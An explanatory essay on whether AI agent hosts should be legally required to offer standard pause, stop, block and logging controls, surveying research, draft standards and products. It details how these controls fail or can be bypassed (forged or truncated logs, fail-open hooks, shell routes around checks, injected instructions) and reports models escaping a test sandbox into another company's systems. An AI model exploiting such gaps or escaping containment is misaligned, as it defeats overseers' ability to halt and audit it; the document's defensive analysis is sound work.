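# Should agent hosts be required to expose standard oversight and interruption interfaces?

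## What an agent host is and what is being proposed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions such as searching a database, editing a file or paying a bill, while people check on it only occasionally. The model produces only text, so other software has to read that text, carry out the action it describes and return the result. That software, or a service built on it, is the agent host. It runs the agent's loop, holds its credentials (the passwords and access tokens that let it into other systems) and carries out its actions. Businesses that use agents need ways to halt them, refuse particular actions and find out afterwards what happened, and the host is an obvious place to build these controls. Whether the law should require every host to offer the same controls is a newer and less settled question.

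### The agent loop

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle accounts payable, the bills it owes its suppliers. This main agent updates the company's ledger and starts and directs two other agents, called subagents. One reads incoming invoices and compares them with purchase orders, and the other sends payments through the bank. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this as one of three simple designs for agents that work together, in which a coordinating agent calls specialised agents much as it would call any other tool.

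The loop behind such an agent is short. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps carry over to invoices:

1. The host assembles a prompt, which contains the agent's instructions, a list of the tools it may use and the task, such as "process today's invoices".
2. The host sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs: pay this supplier, at this account, this amount.
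3. The host checks the request against whatever rules it has, perhaps asks a person, and then executes it.
4. The host adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn of conversation, so a person who sees only the final message may miss nearly everything the agent did.

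The most important moment for control is between the model's request and the host's execution of it. If the model requests a payment, the host can still refuse, wait or ask someone before any money moves. Programmers can place an interception point (also called a hook) there, which is a fixed place in the loop where the host calls outside code before continuing. A later refusal may be useless if the action can't be undone. IMDA lists payments, permanent deletions and sent messages among the irreversible actions for which a company should consider requiring human approval.

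A host cannot control everything its agent does. Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can access, covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Bolin points out that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Codex can also give the model a web search tool that belongs to the model's API, the online service through which Codex reaches the model, and those searches run on the API operator's machines. Similarly, the accounts-payable agent's host can decline to send a payment order, but once the bank has the order, the host can only ask the bank to cancel it.

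### The host and its neighbours

This software has no agreed name. OpenAI's engineers call it a harness, while *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "AI agent" only for the coordinating wrapper and treats the model as an outside supplier. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, uses "host" for the program that manages those connections, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy. Microsoft uses the word similarly in its Agent Control Specification, an open draft standard for checks on agents, in which the host applies the verdict of each check the specification defines.

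Several other parties contribute to a working agent, and each sees a different part of what the accounts-payable agent does.

- The model developer trains the model and usually sells access to it. It receives the prompts and returns the tool calls, but unless it is also the host it does not hold the company's bank credentials.
- The cloud provider rents out the computers. It can switch off a server, but from outside the software it cannot easily tell a payment from a ledger entry.
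- The tool provider runs whatever the agent acts on: the bank, the ledger software, a supplier's website. It sees the request that reaches it and little else. Under the Model Context Protocol the full conversation stays with the host.
- The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work, sets its task and bears the loss if it pays a fraudulent invoice.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single entity controls this whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act assigns duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. A company that sells a hosted agent would often count as a system provider, but the Act has no separate category for whoever runs the loop. The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework comes closer by separating platform providers from the system providers and app developers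 who build on their platforms, though either group could do the hosting.

A good reason to define the host by what it does is that a duty to pause an agent should fall on someone who can pause it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of an AI system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

A definition by function is hard to apply when firms divide the function. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with separate parts: a harness that runs the loop, a sandbox where code executes, a log of every event and a vault for credentials. The harness never receives the credentials, because a separate proxy fetches them from the vault and makes the call to the outside service. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* adds that the sandbox can be in Anthropic's cloud or on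 the customer's own infrastructure. If it is on the customer's infrastructure, Anthropic runs the loop and the customer runs the machine where the agent's code executes, so each firm hosts part of the agent. A law would have to specify which firm is responsible for a command that is still running in the customer's sandbox after Anthropic has halted the loop.

### Three arrangements

Firms vary a good deal in how many roles they fill. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI develops the model, runs the loop and supplies the virtual computer on which the agent works. Most of the other products depend on another developer's model, usually from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

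HubSpot, a business software company, offers a typical hosted enterprise platform. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. The customer fills in templates and decides which actions need approval. Agents that customers create require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of whom fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

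Codex's command-line version, by contrast, runs on the user's own laptop. OpenAI wrote the host software and published its code, but the user operates it. The software is not tied to any particular model, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), so the user can also connect it to a different one. If the user does so, OpenAI may have no part in the session beyond having written the program.

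Running an open-source agent on a rented server splits the roles among more parties. Seven of the 30 products in the index publish the code of their agent framework or harness, among them n8n, a German tool for building automated workflows. A company could install such code on a machine rented from a cloud provider, connect a model from another firm and run its accounts-payable agent without buying a hosted agent service.

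| Role | Hosted platform (HubSpot Breeze) | Coding agent on a laptop (Codex) | Open-source agent on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops the model | OpenAI | OpenAI, or another firm the user chooses | Any firm the company chooses |
| Writes the host software | HubSpot | OpenAI | The open-source project |
| Runs the host software | HubSpot | The user | The company |
| Supplies the machine | HubSpot or its cloud supplier | The user or an employer | The cloud provider |
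| Deploys the agent | HubSpot's customer | The user or an employer | The company |

The same people write and run the host software only on the hosted platform. A rule that binds "hosts" therefore has to specify whether it applies to the developer or the operator. The developer can build a pause control into the software, but an operator with access to the code can remove it.

### The proposal

The proposal would legally require every agent host to offer, through one published interface, controls that let a supervisor pause or stop an agent, block a proposed action and read a log of what happened. The supervisor is the person or program entitled to watch the agent and use the controls, such as the company's finance controller or a monitoring program that looks for unusual payments. Pausing suspends the agent and keeps its state so that it can resume. Stopping permanently ends the agent's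 run and anything it started, which for the accounts-payable agent includes the subagent that sends the money. Blocking refuses one action while the agent continues running. The action log records what the agent proposed, what the host allowed and what the agent did. "Interface" means a set of commands that other software can send, whether or not there is also a button on a screen.

The proposal bundles together existence, sameness and compulsion, and people can reasonably accept one of these and reject the others.

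The controls exist if each host has them in some form. The finance controller can then halt the accounts-payable agent, but the method depends on the host.

Sameness means the controls work the same way on every host. Suppose the company runs its accounts-payable agent on one platform and its sales agent on another. If one has a pause button in a web console and the other a typed command, the supervisor has to learn two procedures, and a monitoring program needs separate code for each. Microsoft reports that its customers have a similar problem. Each of the main agent frameworks has its own hooks, so a company has to rewrite the same rule for every framework it uses, and its security team has no single place to write or audit the rules. Microsoft has its own specification to promote, but the problem it describes follows directly from the variety of frameworks. Shared command names would not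 be enough to fix it, because hosts can give the same command different effects. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that an interrupted agent might abort immediately or finish its current step. For the accounts-payable agent, that could determine whether a payment goes out.

Compulsion means that the law makes hosts comply, whereas Microsoft's specification is voluntary. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agentic systems and found strong commercial reasons to include features such as interruption, since they make a product easier to use. They still favour regulating these features, because developers might otherwise drop them for convenience or under market pressure. But they would start with the features that vendors have the least reason to build voluntarily, such as a display showing whether an agent's sandbox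 is still intact. By that reasoning, a legal requirement is less necessary for an ordinary pause button than for a control that mainly serves outsiders, such as a log that another company's software can read.

A law could require hosts to be able to stop an agent without requiring them all to do it the same way. Such a law is a capability mandate, a legal duty to be able to do something by whatever means. The host of the accounts-payable agent could comply with a button, a telephone line to an engineer or a script that shuts down the agent's process, provided the agent halts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is a capability mandate for developers. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, it would require them to maintain the technical means of shutting a model down immediately. An interface mandate is a legal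 duty to offer the ability through one specified, common interface. The host would have to accept the same pause command as every other host and respond to it in the same way. It would also need the capability itself, because acknowledging the command while letting the payments continue would satisfy only the form of the rule.

Feng and colleagues cite older laws on user interfaces that fall at different points between these types. Accessibility law in the United States and the European Union requires that people with visual and motor impairments be able to perceive and operate an interface, but leaves much of the design open, as a capability mandate does. The one-click unsubscribe button that several jurisdictions require in marketing emails is closer to an interface mandate, although each sender still designs its own. A common interface for agent hosts would demand more than either example,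 because competing companies would have to accept identical commands from a third party's software.

Anthropic's account of its own service gives some support both to the common worry that technology will outgrow an interface fixed in law and to the view that a simple interface can last. Its engineers had added a workaround to their harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the workaround became useless. A statute that prescribed such details would become outdated. But the same engineers rebuilt the service around a few simple interfaces that they expect to outlast any particular implementation. They modeled these on the operating-system command for reading a file, which works on both a 1970s disk and a modern drive. Pause and stop commands may be simple enough to last as well.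 However, Anthropic was designing for its own product, and rival vendors would first have to agree on what the commands mean.

The question became pressing in 2026 as agents moved into everyday business use and governments began to respond. In February the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), prioritizes agent identity, authorization and security. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and the Kill Switch bill followed two days later, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.

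## What pausing, blocking and logging each require

An idle agent is easy to halt. Halting is harder when an agent has actions under way, subagents running or work scheduled for later.

Much depends on when an action counts as done. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) puts this at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer undo the action by itself. For a payment, that is roughly when the bank accepts the order.

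Khan sets out four rules that a customer would reasonably expect a host's controls to follow:

1. While the agent waits for approval, no action under control takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When the agent resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the host has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks with short scripted workflows, and none followed all four. A legal definition would have to rule out these failures.

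### Pausing

To pause an agent, the host must stop asking the model for further steps, start no new tool calls and save enough state to resume later. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) defines a pause as an operation that takes the agent's current state, a condition for resuming and an optional timeout, and returns a saved state with a resumption token. The token is an identifier that the supervisor later sends back to restart that run.

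When a host pauses an agent, it has to save more than the conversation. Just before a payment, for example, it also needs to save the exact payment order, a checkpoint to return to and an idempotency token, a unique number that lets the bank recognise a repeated order and pay it only once.

In Tallam's definition, a paused agent resumes when the condition holds or when the timeout expires. If the host pauses the accounts-payable agent over a suspicious invoice and the finance controller is at lunch when the timeout expires, the payment would go out by default. A mandate would have to specify what happens when a pause expires, and for payments a stop is the safer choice.

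Resuming can also repeat work. LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. If a single step pays a deposit and then asks for approval to pay the balance, approval triggers a second deposit. Three of the other frameworks keep completed work and avoid this.

Pausing one branch of an agent's work may leave others running. Suppose a model calls two tools in the same turn, one to pay a supplier and one to email the supplier that the money is on its way, and only the payment needs approval. All five frameworks that can hold an action for approval would hold the payment and send the email. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph to find which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause ran, and none of the 694 that came later or depended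 on the approval did.

Even if the email never needed approval, a supervisor who pauses an agent because something looks wrong expects the whole agent to stop. An interface therefore needs separate commands for holding one action and for pausing the run. The problem is probably uncommon in everyday use. On ten tasks designed to make such mixed requests possible, GPT-4o produced them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural tasks, the models Khan tested made their changes one at a time. But those models are old, and Khan could also induce mixed requests by planting malicious instructions in what the agent read.

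Subagents complicate pausing further. In the system that *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes, a subagent that pauses returns control to its parent, the parent pauses too, and the question reaches whoever is running the system. When a supervisor pauses an agent, its subagents must pause too. Otherwise the payments subagent will keep working through the batch it already has.

Holding a paused agent uses resources because the host must keep its sandbox and history available. But hosts already do a lot of this. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 production coding sessions and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime executing and the rest waiting, mostly for one to ten minutes at a time and sometimes overnight.

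While the agent is paused, somebody may pay the invoice manually. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models and found that they often kept relying on outdated assumptions after an interruption changed the task. To resume safely, the agent would therefore need to reread the ledger before its next payment.

### Stopping

A stop needs no resumption token, but it has to reach everything the agent started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives a testable definition, based largely on building a desktop agent host called Crewroom. After accepting a stop, the host starts no tools and sends no requests to the model. It withdraws any open approval request, because otherwise someone could click "allow" on an old prompt and trigger a payment. It also stops the subagents and records who ordered the stop. If the conversation later continues, the host must not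 tell the model anything false about which actions ran.

Crewroom itself failed part of this test. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, and the host immediately reported that it had aborted, but in all three trials the command ran to completion. Khan found a similar fault in all six frameworks, and it depended on details that no supervisor would see. The same simple tool stopped cleanly under the Python version of LangGraph but ran to completion under the JavaScript version.

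The host has three ways to deal with an action that is already running. It can ask the tool to cancel, but the host described in *Agentao* (2026) can pass a cancellation only to tools that support it. It can kill the process that runs the tool, which loses partial work. Or it can wait for the action to finish and report that it finished. Any of these may be reasonable, provided the host doesn't report that the action has stopped before it has.

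Revoking credentials blocks some actions by processes the host failed to stop. For example, a leftover process can't pay anyone once the bank rejects its access token. Tallam would give each subagent no more authority than its parent has, and only for a limited time. A subagent would then eventually lose its access even if nobody found it.

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget when stopping an agent. If the accounts-payable agent runs at seven every morning, ending the current run doesn't cancel tomorrow's. Joshi describes a related fault, in which a crash-recovery marker survives a deliberate stop, so a restart resumes the work the person had ended. To stop an agent for good, the host also has to clear its timers, queued messages and recovery markers.

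All of this takes time, and a fast agent does a good deal in the meantime. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The figure applies to OpenAI's research workloads and not to commercial agent hosts, so it is borrowed here purely as an illustration. Assume that an agent takes 20 actions a minute:

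- One agent takes 20 × 35/60 ≈ 12 more actions between the order and the halt.
- Fifty agents take 50 × 20 × 35/60 ≈ 583.

The rate of 20 actions a minute is also an assumption. If each agent were active only a fifth of the time, like the median coding session above, the averages would fall to about 2 actions for one agent and 117 for fifty. But a supervisor is more likely to order a stop while the agents are busy.

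The 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to intervene. If the finance controller takes five minutes to notice a problem, each agent has taken 100 actions, and fifty agents have taken 5,000. Noticing a minute earlier would prevent more actions than cutting the halt from 35 seconds to five. Halting the model's output also doesn't stop a tool call that is already running.

### Blocking

A block avoids this delay because the host decides whether to allow the action before it takes effect. The decision has to cover the action's exact inputs, because paying a regular supplier may be routine but paying that supplier $90,000 at a new bank account is not.

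The model also needs to be told when an action is refused, or it may try to get the same result another way. *Agentao* therefore turns every refusal into a message telling the model not to retry the action by other means.

Every action has to pass the check, an old principle of secure design that security engineers call complete mediation. Suppose the host checks every use of the payment tool, but the agent can also send the same order to the bank by running commands on a computer. The check then protects the company only if the agent uses the payment tool. Commands are hard to interpret reliably. Joshi's rule is that a host may run a command without asking only if it can interpret every character exactly as the computer will, a standard Crewroom did not meet.

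Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action with outside effects. It prevented all the violations Khan had measured on the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made. The guarantee holds only if no action can bypass SoundGate. Khan uses the operating system to stop network traffic from bypassing it, but other channels, such as shared files, need their own restrictions.

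Checking actions one at a time can still miss a harmful sequence. For example, ten $900 payments may each fall below a $1,000 approval limit. Tallam's checker therefore keeps a history of the session and checks each action against it.

A check at the start also can't catch a long action that goes wrong halfway, so a host that can block actions still needs to be able to stop them while they run. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated robot trials with an oversight layer separate from the agent. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed while an action was running, unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer.

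If the check breaks or doesn't respond, a fail-closed host refuses the action and a fail-open host allows it. OpenAI built Control Room to fail closed, so model output stops if Control Room goes down. Tallam also makes failing closed the default.

Failing closed makes every agent depend on the checker. An outage on the last day of the month could leave all the suppliers unpaid, and an attacker who wanted to disrupt the company would only have to take the checker down. After a few outages, managers may be tempted to switch it off. Failing open lets work continue, but it removes the protection when something is already wrong and gives a fraudster a reason to break the checker first.

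Whether to fail open or closed depends on the action. Reading an invoice can often fail open, since any payment based on it will face its own check, but the payment should fail closed. Khan's four rules don't determine which to use, because a host that held every action forever would satisfy all of them. A mandate would need a rule about when held actions get an answer.

### Six primitives and one principle

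Tallam thinks that "allow" and "deny" are too few answers for an agent and proposes six interruption primitives, meaning basic ways to intervene.

| Primitive | What the host does | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition holds or a timeout expires | Hold a payment while the host rechecks the agent's authority |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person or a more authorised agent, and waits | Ask the finance controller about a new bank account |
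| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Let it read the ledger but not change it |
| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action before it commits | Replace an account number with a coded reference |
| Defer | Waits for a condition until a deadline, then decides again | Pay once the warehouse confirms delivery |
| Rollback | Returns to a checkpoint and reverses what the agent has done since | Undo the ledger entries from a faulty batch |

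The host can apply these controls at seven points in the loop, from forming the plan to sealing the log entry. Intervening at the plan is the most powerful option, according to Tallam, but most current software offers its least explicit hook there. The commit point is the last point at which refusing an action is enough to stop it.

Rollback requires the most from a host, which needs a checkpoint before each action and a way to reverse it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. Tallam proposes that companies label these actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for them.

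Tallam argues, without a formal proof, that the six commands cover every intervention a company needs, and has tested only the decision-making core. The list does not fit a mandate well. Modify and rollback depend so heavily on the particular tool that a common interface could hardly guarantee them. The list also lacks a command to end a run permanently. An indefinite pause serves as a refusal, but it does not by itself revoke credentials or clear schedules.

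The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities that followed an international meeting in May, has a companion report on managing agents with a principle of interruptibility. Under this principle, people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the controls. The duties fall on different parties:

- Agent developers build the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system. The controls should allow graduated responses, from slowing an agent down through pausing and isolating it to ending it.
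- Deployers decide how serious a problem must be to justify each response.
- Whoever controls the execution environment reverses the agent's effects when necessary. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

This goes further than the proposed mandate, which does not include reversal. It is also hard to satisfy literally, because some actions are irreversible and halting an agent "at any point" is not always safe.

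### Safe states and hard cases

An agent is in a safe state if halting it leaves nothing half done that causes harm. A host can't always bring an agent to a safe state immediately, as three cases show.

Suppose the payments subagent has sent a supplier $8,000. The bank has accepted the order, but the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid. If the host halts the agent now, the next person or agent to check the ledger may pay the invoice again. But under Joshi's definition, the host may not start another tool after a stop, including the one that would correct the ledger.

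The law could let the agent finish this one step, or the host's own recovery code could finish it. Using the recovery code seems better, because a supervisor who has lost confidence in an agent will not want that agent writing to the ledger. Recovery depends on the log. Joshi's rule is to record every call with outside effects before it runs. After a crash, the host marks any call without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The host can do the same after a stop, then ask the bank what happened and correct the ledger.

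A supervisor halts an agent halfway through migrating a company's supplier records to a new database format. If the database treats the migration as a single transaction, it discards the partial work, so an immediate stop is safe. If the migration runs in batches, it is safe to stop only between batches. Pausing can be worse than stopping, because a suspended agent may keep the records locked. Rolling back the migration is also difficult if other agents have changed the same records in the meantime.

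A workable interface would therefore offer an immediate stop and a stop at the next safe point. If the agent did not reach a safe point within a time limit, the host would stop it immediately. The host would report which kind of stop occurred and what remains unfinished.

If an outside firm runs the subagent that reads a company's invoices, the company's own host can't kill a process on that firm's machines. It can send a stop request, revoke any credentials it lent and refuse further results.

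*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) calls for standardised ways to stop both single actions and whole runs, and for reliable tracking of every task an agent has delegated. Its proposal is for a controlled marketplace of agents, where an operator could keep a list of delegated tasks. Independent companies share no such list, and the outside firm may have passed the work on again. An accurate reply to the supervisor would be that the host has stopped its own work and asked the outside firm to stop, but that the firm has not yet confirmed. This case is also the best argument for standard interfaces, because the request is useless unless the other firm's host understands it.

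### Logging

In Tallam's design, each entry in the action log records the full chain of delegation, the decision, the rules behind it and whether each system carried it out. Each entry also holds identifiers that link it to related entries, so an investigator can follow a payment from the main agent to the subagent.

Making a log tamper-evident is fairly easy. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes, and each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes:

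hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, the content of entry *n*)

The log chains its entries together using SHA-256, a standard hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later hashes that depend on it. The host can still erase personal data when the law requires it, because the chain is computed from hashes of that data, not the data itself.

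*BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so someone can delete the last hour of entries undetected. Anyone with full control of the log can also rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes. The remedy is to give another party the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals.

Completeness is much harder, because a hash chain does not reveal that the host never wrote an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and lists completeness as a non-goal. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the host software was the only writer of the record. They then made one host falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain still verified in all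 28 runs.

Gaps in logs also occur without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit is general. If a host's log shows a valid approval for every payment, the log would look the same had the agent also made an unapproved payment that the host left out. No sound rule can therefore conclude from the log alone that a person approved every payment. A single logged payment without an approval is enough to disprove the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

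The solution is a second record that the host doesn't write. Dai and colleagues separately recorded the traffic between host and model, then checked that record and the host's log against each other. In one set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. For payments, the bank statement already provides such a record. Reading a confidential file may leave no record outside the host unless the company routes the request through a gateway that keeps its own. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the entries on each channel so that an omission leaves a gap in the sequence, but this works only on channels that someone is watching.

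A mandate that only required hosts to expose their own logs would help with ordinary faults but do little against a host that wants to conceal something. If regulators want to rely on the logs, they need to require that a party other than the host also record the most consequential actions.

Even with two complete records, a logged click on "approve" shows only that someone using the finance controller's account clicked. Zhao would require separate proof of authorisation from a server outside the agent's control. The proof would name the exact action, which for a payment means the recipient and the amount. This proof is better evidence of what the controller approved, but it can't show whether the controller understood the payment.

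## What hosts and draft standards offer today

Existing hosts offer most of these controls in some form, but nearly every vendor has built its own version. Several groups drafted common standards during 2026. The drafts have very similar rules for blocking an action but include much less on pausing or reversing one.

### What 30 products document

The broadest survey of agent products is the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including its approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. They worked from public documents, tried demos where they could, and ran no experiments.

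| What the public documents show | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | 4 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with the model's reasoning | 10 |
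| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

The four products without a documented stop are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Staufer and colleagues don't classify the other six. MobileAgent and n8n publish their code, so whoever runs them can at least kill the process, but a HubSpot customer can't.

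Some existing stops are crude. On certain enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A company with an accounts-payable agent and a sales agent on such a platform would have to stop both to hold one suspicious payment. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. On six enterprise platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works without human involvement.

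These counts could be wrong in either direction. A product may have a stop button that its public documents don't mention. Staufer and colleagues invited every company to correct its entry, but only 23% responded and only four sent substantive comments. A documented stop may also not work, because all six frameworks that Khan tested could report a cancellation while an action was still running. The index describes products as of the end of 2025, and some have changed a good deal since.

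### Microsoft's specification for blocking

The most detailed attempt at a common interface is the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft announced in early June 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). It standardises the exchange between the host, which keeps running the agent's loop, and a separate policy checker.

Microsoft defines eight interception points: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the session ends. At each point the host sends the checker a snapshot of what is going on. The checker turns the snapshot into a standard policy input, which for a payment would contain:

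- the interception point, here "before a tool call"
- the target of the check, here the recipient and the amount
- the snapshot itself, with whatever else the host has passed along, such as earlier tool calls and approvals
- annotations, meaning results from other programs, such as a fraud detector's score
- facts about the tool, such as its name and security clearance.

The checker then applies the customer's rules and returns a verdict. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed but records a warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to an approver. According to the documentation in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the host must refuse the action if no approver is available. The documentation also lists a fifth verdict, "transform", which changes the action before it runs.

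The checker has no memory, so a rule against splitting a large payment into ten small ones works only if the host includes earlier payments in every snapshot. The host also has to enforce the verdict, so a faulty or malicious host could make a payment that the checker had denied.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* applies all this to an agent that sends email. A short configuration file, the manifest, configures the host to check the policy before and after each use of the email tool. The policy denies messages to one outside domain, rewrites messages that contain a tracking token, and allows everything else. The tutorial then sends three emails.

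1. A customer is to receive the message "Your case is ready." Neither exception applies, so the verdict is "allow". The host runs the email tool, and the checker examines the result before it goes back to the agent.
2. The same customer is to receive the message with a tracking token added. The verdict is "transform". The checker supplies a new body with the token blacked out, and the host sends that.
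3. A partner at the outside domain is to receive the message "Hello." The verdict is "deny", with the reason "external recipient blocked", and the host never runs the email tool.

The tutorial ends with a deliberately broken manifest that points to a tool name missing from the snapshot. The checker can't identify which tool the agent is trying to call, so it denies the call, and even the first, harmless email would not go out.

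The example policy has two flaws. It recognises only one domain as external, so mail to any other outside company would pass. The transform replaces the whole body with a fixed sentence, which would ruin a longer email. These shortcuts are reasonable in a tutorial, but a real company could make the same mistakes, and a standard interface would enforce the flawed policy as written.

Microsoft's main claim is portability. In its announcement, a Python host and a Node host load the same manifest, submit the same email and receive the same denial. Automated tests also check that its software kits for .NET and Rust return identical verdicts for identical snapshots. However, the kits are wrappers around one core program, written in Rust, so the tests show that the wrappers pass data in and out correctly. They don't show that a competitor could write its own checker from the specification and get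 the same answers. Such agreement between independent checkers would matter for a legal standard unless everyone adopted Microsoft's code, which the licence permits.

Even Microsoft's own copy of the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, in its Agent Governance Toolkit, differs from the original. The copy's readme lists five differences, including a new "transform" verdict and a new section for approval settings. Microsoft still labels the specification a public preview and warns that details may change.

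The specification also covers only part of what the mandate would require. It has no command to pause or end a run, and its shutdown point only allows checks and logging for a session that is already closing. The kill switch and quarantine are in a separate draft, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026).

### Three existing interfaces

Hosts already have their own interception points, and the differences among three hosts show how much a common interface would have to reconcile. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Strands Agents, from Amazon Web Services, and Genkit, from Google, are open-source toolkits for building agents.

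| | Claude Code hooks | Strands interventions | Genkit interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where outside code can step in | 33 events | 5 points in the loop | Inside a tool, where its author put an interrupt |
| Who can refuse a tool call | Any hook that runs before the call | Any handler that runs before the call | The client that answers the interrupt |
| If the check itself fails | The action usually goes ahead, unless the hook is set to block | The run fails, unless the handler is set to allow or deny | No separate check exists |
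| On resume | Old hook messages return without rerunning | The interrupted hook or tool runs again | The client supplies a result or has the tool run again |

In Claude Code, a hook is usually a small program that receives a proposed action and can block it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. Exit code 1, the usual way for a program to signal failure, doesn't block anything. If the hook's file is missing, or the hook crashes or times out, the action normally goes ahead. A company can choose to block the action in these cases, but it has to know about the setting. On Windows computers without a program called Git Bash, some failing hooks block the action by default, so the same faulty hook could block an action on one employee's laptop and allow it on another's.

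Claude Code gives a supervisor authority over the user. Employees can't switch off hooks an administrator has installed, and hooks also apply to subagents. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* adds that a hook's refusal holds even when the user has turned off all permission prompts, and that a hook's approval can't override a stricter rule in the settings.

Handlers in Strands Agents' *Interventions* can proceed, deny, guide, confirm or transform. "Guide" cancels the action and tells the model how to do better, and "confirm" pauses for a person to confirm. Handlers can deny an action only before it happens. A denial after a tool has run only produces a warning, which is sensible because the action, such as a payment, may already have gone through. Each handler also has its own failure setting, so a company could let actions continue when a logging handler fails but block them when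 a payment check fails.

Resuming after an approval request can repeat earlier actions. According to Strands Agents, the hook that asked for approval runs again from the start once the answer arrives, so if it emailed the finance controller before asking, the controller gets a second email. In the Python version, other tools in the same batch run while the held one waits, which is the problem Khan found with payments and their notification emails. Strands offers an event that holds the whole batch before any of it runs, but the developer has to choose it.

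Genkit puts the decision to pause inside the tool. If an amount is unusually high, a payment tool could pause and send a question to the client, the app a person uses to interact with the agent. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes two ways to continue. With "respond", the client's answer becomes the tool's result and the tool doesn't run again. With "restart", the tool runs again with its original inputs. Genkit checks both against the session history, so nobody can forge an approval or change the amount.

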